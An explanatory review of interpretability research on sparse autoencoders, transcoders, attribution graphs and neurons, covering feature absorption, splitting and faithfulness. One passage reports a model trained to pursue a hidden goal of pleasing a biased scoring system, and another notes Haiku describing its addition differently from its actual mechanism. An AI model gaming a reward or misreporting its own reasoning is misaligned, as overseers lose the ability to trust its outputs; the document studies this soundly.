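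The researchers checked that the model was relying on the narrow "short" latent for the spelling. The latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching it off cut the score for "S", relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer made a significant difference.

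Absorption is hard to notice because people usually interpret a latent by reading the passages where it is most active, and those passages all fit the description. Someone who relied on such a latent to detect deception would not see the cases it missed.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one feature implies another. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. In the solution people want, both latents are active on "short", one writing a and the other b. In the absorbed solution, the second latent writes a + b by itself, and the first detects a − b, which gives zero when both features are present. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the average penalty is

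p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is how often the two features occur together and p₁₀ is how often the general one occurs alone. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%, so full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. Many SAEs also charge for the length of each latent's direction, and a + b is longer than b. That shrinks the saving, to a penalty of about 0.27, but absorption still pays.

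A wider dictionary has room for more latents like "short", and each can absorb part of a more general feature. Across the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, absorption was more common with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and more common when fewer latents were active at once. Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general latent did not activate at all and a single other latent dominated. But spelling may be an unusually bad case, because every word implies its first letter. The experiments don't measure how often absorption affects concepts that matter for safety.

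### Are latents the basic units?

Many researchers hoped that a wide enough SAE would give a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Leask and colleagues tested, mostly on GPT-2 small, whether SAE features are complete and whether they can be divided.

To test completeness, the researchers added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information the narrower SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the narrower SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new latent has to replace the old ones. There were far too many possible combinations to try them all, so the researchers sorted the latents by how closely each resembled any latent in the narrower dictionary.

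A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Where that latent was active, the narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the wider SAE. Narrow dictionaries therefore miss some concepts entirely, as the missing features for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet suggested. Stitching cannot establish whether wider dictionaries would keep adding new concepts indefinitely, and the widest in the study had 98,304 latents.

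To test whether latents are divisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and described each of the 49,152 original directions with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E meta-latent is what one would expect if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

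Sparsity again explains why a wide dictionary might learn compounds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but each coloured shape then needs two active latents. With nine latents, one for each combination, each coloured shape needs only one. The nine latents contain no more information than the six, and a dictionary that learned the nine would have no latent for "blue".

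The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein latent may be specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, trained to give sparse descriptions, so its pieces need not be basic units either. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found such units. They advise trying several widths and using the one that suits the task.

### Changing only the random seed

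Features can also change when the width stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

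Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the second SAE had no similar latent. A single training run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find.

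Older SAE designs with a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than the newer TopK design, and earlier studies of narrower dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. Longer training also increased agreement. Allowing more active latents is one way to reduce absorption, but it also reduced agreement.

More data makes features more reproducible, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good, but only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. More data did not reliably reduce absorption, and the SAEs trained on less data often had less of it.

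These results don't show that the unshared latents are noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that latents which change with the seed add little to reconstruction or prediction, but fall within the same small subspaces from run to run. Different SAEs may therefore cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. That would reassure someone who wants to reconstruct activations more than someone who wants a list of the model's features.

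### Interpretable latents in an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fact that many latents are easy to describe shows that they reflect what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, then scored the latents by how well a language model's descriptions predicted which tokens would activate them.

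In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the random network overlapped with those for the trained one. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, and an SAE can find latents that respond to single tokens. Such latents are easy to describe. When the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector at every token, the scores fell close to chance.

In the trained models, the latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from a trained model than from a random one, but their experiment shows that a high average description score isn't evidence of this. An intervention such as switching off the "short" latent is much better evidence, because it changes what a trained model does.

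### Dictionaries with levels

If absorption comes from making general and specific features compete, one remedy is to separate them. Matryoshka SAEs divide the dictionary into nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. The small inner group then tends to learn general features. If its "starts with S" latent didn't fire on "short", the group's reconstruction would get worse, so training discourages absorption.

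*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) keeps this training goal and adds an explicit hierarchy. Each narrow latent has a parent and can be active only when the parent is. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to parents that still have a lot of error to explain. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, both designs had less splitting, less absorption and fewer compound latents than a standard TopK SAE. The tree also reconstructed activations better than the other two.

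Matryoshka SAEs do not record which specific latent belongs under which general one. Researchers have usually inferred this from which latents are active together, but Cao and colleagues show that this can mislead. In their example, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as a child of a latent for times such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent was always weakly active on the party names. The tree produces fewer such pairs, though it still has some. Its main drawback is a large number of dead latents, which the researchers attribute to its rigid structure. They tested only GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of up to about 49,000 latents, and at that size the tree had lost most of its advantage over Matryoshka SAEs.

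### The case for stable features

Peng and colleagues argue that standard SAEs might not need the extra structure. They start from the usual linear assumption, that a representation is a sum of feature directions, and add that at most K features are active on any input. They call these features atoms, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE with too few latents for all the atoms still finds the most common ones. A wider SAE keeps those and adds rarer ones. More exactly, an SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

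pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The theorem needs the following:

1. The representation is exactly a sum of this kind, with nothing left over.
2. The directions are different enough that one can work out from the sum which atoms are active.
3. No atom always comes with another. A second theorem relaxes this for parents and children.
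4. The SAE allows the right number of active latents, K, and gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with the evidence that activations lie on curved surfaces. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can produce such surfaces if their activations are correlated, and they show small sets of latents that do this for dates and colours. The guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the nth most common atom falls as 1/n², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide then increases that number less than sixfold, although simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

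The theory and the proof that absorption improves the training objective seem to conflict because they make different assumptions. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, every reduction in activity improves the objective, even when the SAE could keep both latents on. In the theory, the SAE can have up to K active latents and gains nothing by using fewer. The theory also allows a narrow feature to be more strongly active than the general one. Full absorption would then require the general latent to go below zero, which an SAE does not permit.

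The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in all five larger ones. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, an older way to find directions in data.

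The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is wide enough. In the Gemini embedding model, this happened to the latent for words starting with "a". The table shows how often the best such latent was active on words with four different beginnings.

| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
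| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The difference may come from the number of active latents rather than from width. The widest SAE could use 128 active latents, while the two narrower ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the narrower SAEs use as many as the widest, the dip disappeared. Much of what people call feature splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active latents, which fits the finding that sparser SAEs show more feature absorption. This explanation fits less well with the seed experiments, where Paulo and Belrose found less agreement with more active latents. It is consistent with their result only if their SAEs already had more active latents than the right number, which nobody knows for a real model.

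The table also shows a weakness in counting matching directions. At 2,048 latents, the "a" latent still pointed in almost the same direction as its counterpart in the widest dictionary, though it had stopped responding to most of the words. When the researchers matched latents by when they were active, persistence was somewhat lower, at 60% for one model and 66% for the other. The persistent latents also make up only a small share of the largest dictionary. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of its latents, and we don't know how many of the rest would persist in a larger dictionary.

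This is the best evidence so far that SAEs converge on something, and it makes the most pessimistic interpretation of feature splitting less likely. But the evidence comes from an embedding model, which produces one summary vector per text, and the researchers suggest the residual stream of a language model as a natural next test.

### Does a larger model make it worse?

Two of these studies compare models of different sizes, and both appear to show worse results for larger models. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with two different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in Pythia 160M. But the Llama dictionaries had 131,072 latents, four times as many as the Pythia ones, and larger dictionaries also agreed less when trained on the same model.

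The comparison with random networks has the same problem. In Anthropic's original study, description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues still saw a gap in Pythia 70M, but it narrowed as the models grew, and by 6.9 billion parameters the scores no longer clearly separated trained models from random ones. They gave every SAE 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, so the dictionaries grew too, from about 33,000 latents for the smallest model to 262,000 for the largest. They suspect that latents in wider dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to describe, which would raise the scores whatever the model had learned.

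The largest model in the absorption and stitching studies was Gemma 2 2B, and neither study isolates the effect of model size. The San Francisco example shows that splitting occurs in a production model, but not whether it is more common there. Testing that would require training SAEs of equal width on a series of models from one family, with several seeds for each model, and varying the number of active latents separately. OpenAI had such a series of models when it measured how reconstruction error grows with model size, but it did not report whether the latents stayed the same. For anyone working on a frontier model, the distinction between model size and dictionary width may matter little, since larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and wider dictionaries bring these problems with them.

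## Do attribution graphs explain what production models do?

A list of features, however stable, describes what a model represents at some point in its computation, but not how the model gets from one feature to the next or to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding this out. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method largely on an 18-layer research model (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

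### Imitating the MLP blocks

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents are hard to trace from layer to layer because each latent feeds into many nonlinear neurons in the MLP blocks, so its effect depends on which other latents are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the block. It has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input. Researchers call the entries in its dictionary "features", although, like an SAE's latents, they may not match anything the model represents.

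*Transcoders* had a small-model trial first. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested them on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

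aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, Eₗ is the encoder for that layer, aₗ lists how active that layer's features are, and Dₖ,ₗ contains the directions that features from layer k write into layer l. Training brings each ŷₗ close to the real MLP output while keeping few features active.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features write to many layers, and models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb's, ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately on each layer, produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

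This approach requires a much larger transcoder. For a model with L layers, the transcoder needs L(L + 1)/2 sets of output directions, which is 903 for a model with 42 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. Once trained, the transcoder can be used for any number of prompts.

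### From a replacement model to a graph

The rest of the method goes as follows.

1. Swap every MLP block for the transcoder's imitation of it. The result is the replacement model.
2. Choose a prompt, run the original model on it, and record where each attention head looks. Freeze these attention patterns, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps.
3. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation.
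4. Calculate how much each active feature influenced each later one and the output.
5. Prune the features and connections that had little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group the ones that play the same role.
7. Change a group of features in the original model and check whether the output and the other groups respond as the graph predicts. This resembles activation patching, but researchers change features instead of whole heads.

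Freezing attention in step 2 makes everything between two features linear. The influence of feature s on feature t is then

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections, so the graph accounts for all of it.

Adding the error terms makes the replacement's output exactly match the original model's on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms are defined to produce it. They also have no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to an error term stops there.

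For pruning, the method ignores the signs of the connections and scales those entering each node to add up to 1. It multiplies these shares along each path, then adds up the results for all paths to the output. If Texas features supply 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output, that path has an influence of 30%. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold, while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

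### The research model and Haiku

The table compares the largest transcoder for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the research model's, with more than twice as many active at once, but its error was still almost twice as high. This fits OpenAI's finding that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Haiku's transcoder also had to imitate the model on the chat-style data used in fine-tuning, whereas the research model had only been pretrained.

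Ameisen and colleagues also ran the 18-layer replacement model without error terms. Its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They chose prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens.

The share of a graph that depends on error terms varies by prompt. When the 18-layer model completed a phrase from patent documents with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and 39% to error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the error terms' share was 63%. Errors compound across steps, so if they make up a fifth of the input at each step, only 64% of the influence can be traced back through two steps. Haiku's higher reconstruction error suggests that its graphs depend on error terms even more.

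In other ways the larger model was easier to explain. Both models add two-digit numbers with similar families of features, but Haiku's are more precise. The researchers used Haiku for their main example because its patterns were clearer. Haiku also shared more features across translations of a paragraph than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. These results are signs of the crisper concepts Olah expected in stronger models, though they come from only two models.

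### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences without representing the state.

The graph contained both a route through Texas and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the route through Texas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both activated "say Austin".

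The researchers then inhibited each group in the real model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

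Part of this agreement is automatic. The intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so features directly connected within that range must respond as the graph predicts. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence, because they depend on what the rest of the model does.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model. They ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have changed the answer to Sacramento. Similar swaps worked with other places, but features for places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, so they may fit this circuit less naturally.

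Haiku has a late feature that resembles the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. It makes "Austin" less likely just when "Austin" is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

### Rhymes, sums and a hidden goal

Haiku writes one token at a time, but when it writes verse, it sometimes chooses a line's rhyme before starting the line rather than looking for one at the end. Asked for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like", which comes earlier in the second line and sets up a comparison with a starving rabbit.

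When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". Changing the planned word affected the ending only if they did it at the line break. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

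For 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One estimated the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit. In that route, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated features for answers ending in 5. Together, the routes gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

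Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the estimate mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so the graph did not predict every result correctly.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in astronomical tables, a spreadsheet and academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. They had not set out to study citations, so the feature helped them find a use of addition they might not have thought to test.

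They also studied a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing a scoring system with known biases. When asked about law schools, it ended 42% of its answers with advice to call 9-1-1 and 56% with encouragement to vote. Inhibiting features that represent the scoring system's biases lowered these rates to 6% and 0%. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the graph showed that most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features, so training had also built in the habit more directly.

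### One prompt in four

The case studies that Lindsey and colleagues present are their successes. They estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The most basic gap is that attribution graphs don't explain attention. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" comes up again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" influenced the model. It leaves out how the model matched the second "Aunt" to the first, the defining step of an induction head, which researchers had already explained in two-layer models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge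 that this could be seen as a regression.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to features for text following "(b)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. Lieberum and colleagues had studied a similar task in Chinchilla, focusing mainly on attention heads.

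Error terms can also hide the important step. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, but the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. A transcoder learns from typical text and probably does worst on strange inputs, which makes attacks that use such inputs harder to study.

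The graphs also leave out inactive features, although the answer can depend on a feature being inactive. When Haiku is asked a question, its "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To find this suppression, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. This method works only if someone already suspects which prompts to compare.

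Transcoders also inherit the problem of feature splitting. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. Grouping related features by hand hides the splitting on a single prompt, but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

### Hours of work per graph

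Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes a few hours of human work, for prompts of only tens of words. Someone has to read text examples that activate each feature, decide what the feature represents, group it with others and plan the interventions. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic ways of grouping features, but none covered all the groupings they needed. They also found that labels written by people were generally more reliable than automatic ones.

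People also mislabel features, even for addition. The researchers at first labelled a feature for 6 plus 9 as one for sums ending in 5, because they had looked only at ordinary text that activated it. They caught such errors by testing the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so mistakes in labelling features for refusals would be much harder to find.

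The work grows quickly with prompt length. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features and a 2,000-token prompt has about 470,000. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so the longer prompt has about 10,000 times as many. Pruning removes most of them, but Anthropic said that understanding the thousands of words in a modern model's written reasoning would require improvements to both the method and how people interpret its results.

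The low success rate limits what the graphs can contribute to safety. Researchers learn something when they find a worrying mechanism and confirm it by intervention, but if they find none, one may still exist in a part that the method misses. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can accurately predict an MLP block's output while computing it differently. Ameisen and colleagues call this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness. To measure it, they changed the activations in the 18-layer model, made the same change in its replacement, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers, the discrepancies built up and the sizes of the effects diverged badly.

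Larger dictionaries matched the model's predictions more often, but in this test they were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so matching the model's outputs better did not make them more faithful to its internal computation. The graphs do carry real information about the model. Over 20 prompts, the influence a graph assigned to a pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. The published interventions are a coarser check because they usually changed whole groups of features at once, often at unnatural strengths, and used the range of layers with the largest effect.

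Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case where the right mechanism is known. The layer to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same mechanism. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The mechanism needs three active features to handle this input. The transcoder instead learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer, and it adjusted the other three to stay off. This took one active feature instead of three, which the sparsity penalty rewards.

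Someone studying the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised something. The transcoder also makes each of the three outputs appear to depend on all three inputs. Olah removed the memorised feature by penalising the transcoder whenever it responded differently from the layer to small changes in the input, though the other features remained slightly distorted. This result is preliminary, and Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these responses.

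Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network that computes a logical formula in two steps. The transcoder got every answer right, but it used only first-layer features that wrote the final answer directly, omitting the second step. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases only slightly when an active feature writes to another layer, but much more when a new feature activates there. The study also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

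This bias doesn't undermine the Dallas result. A transcoder that skips steps would tend to omit Texas, yet Texas appeared in the graph and swapping it changed the answer. The bias matters more when a graph shows a direct connection, such as the one from Dallas to Austin, because the model might take that shortcut or the transcoder might have removed a step.

A related doubt is whether attribution graphs accurately show how models add. Other researchers have evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, whereas the graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely describe the same method at different levels. But a transcoder's training doesn't reward it for preserving a curved shape, so it may break the curve into pieces. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in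 Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model detects the approaching end of a line by rotating a representation of the character count inside its attention blocks. Attribution graphs are poorly suited to finding this mechanism because they freeze attention and may split up curves.

### Other models and later use

Anthropic released software for the method in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), and other groups soon repeated the work on small open models. In a joint report by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B on a prompt about Dallas. The graph has Texas features, then "say Austin" features, and direct connections from Dallas to Austin, as in Haiku. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that mark where a clause ends, and changing them altered how the model continued an ambiguous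 sentence. According to the report, behaviours in these small models were often less interesting than Haiku's, and error terms often obstructed the analysis, as they did in Haiku. So at least some of the failures on Haiku are not due to its size.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on a mechanism that others had already studied, which is how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The transcoder produced useful features without special tuning, such as one that is active only for years ending in a number close to 11 and promotes larger numbers. It also produced one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The overall account differed somewhat from the earlier one, mainly because many of the features responded to so few inputs. Their narrowness may come from the transcoder's bias toward sparse explanations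 and not from GPT-2.

Producing a graph is now quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces planning in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and reports that a graph takes from a few seconds for the smallest model to a minute or two for the largest. It limits time and memory by tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers software for training cross-layer transcoders. By the time of the joint report, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia.

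Automation has helped less with interpreting the graphs. The joint report listed as an open question whether software could group features, pick out the important paths and test them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group and label features automatically, which would remove one of the slowest steps. But when *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text, human experts still worked out the final circuit from each graph.

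Anthropic has continued to use the graphs on production models. It lists them in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card among the interpretability methods it experimented with as practical tools for its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes a simpler method, which applies an SAE to one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and uses gradients to pick out the features that affected the output. This takes less compute than tracing a path through every layer, but it cannot show the intermediate steps.

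The number of feature activations to interpret is still a problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of them, many about syntax or word choice. As a possible remedy, the researchers averaged Qwen2.5-7B's activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which leaves one set of active features per turn instead of one per token. A language model judge preferred these features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But they scored 74% at distinguishing one turn from nine others, compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because they lose much of the detail about particular words.

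## Was it a mistake to give up on individual neurons?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders leave part of a model unexplained and can misrepresent how it works, because each is a second network that learns to imitate the first. Neurons avoid both problems because they are the model's own parts. Researchers gave up on neurons as units of explanation because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and had helped produce much of that evidence.

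### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known example comes from *Zoom In*, which described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Zoom In* also traced a circuit in which a clear car detector fed into a group of neurons that mostly detect dogs. It suggested that the network was storing the car among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. In the last layer, almost none of the neurons could be easily interpreted.

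Language models seemed even harder to understand. An article in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, called the failure to understand their MLP layers "a major blocker to further progress". When Anthropic trained its first SAE, on a one-layer transformer, a researcher rated neurons and SAE latents from 0 to 14 for how clear and consistent an explanation they allowed. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Poor tools can't easily explain this gap, because the rater judged both in the same way. But the model had only 512 neurons for text of every kind, so the result may be weak evidence about larger models.

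OpenAI tried to explain neurons automatically. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to study all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation, such as "references to movies".
2. Given only this explanation, GPT-4 guessed the neuron's activation at each token of other passages.
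3. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% were interpretable by the most generous measure the team used. Average scores were lower for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

A low score can mean that the neuron is hard to interpret or that the explanation is bad. One short phrase will be a poor description of a neuron with three distinct functions, even if each function is easy to understand. Newer methods, such as the one in *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), split a neuron's activity into several modes and describe each separately.

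The field mostly concluded that neurons were the problem and that superposition was the cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as the consensus that researchers must move beyond the neuron as a unit. But superposition is only one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that many neurons respond to several things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have polysemanticity without superposition. Cammarata accepts that many neurons are polysemantic but disputes that superposition is the reason.

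### Goodfire's case

Cammarata's main estimate is about "poles" of neurons. The neurons in most current language models differ slightly from the simple ones described earlier, because each one multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream x:

h = SiLU(w₁·x) × (w₂·x)

The first factor acts as a gate, because SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can be strongly active with either sign. Each sign is called a pole, and the neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream at the positive pole and subtracts it at the negative one.

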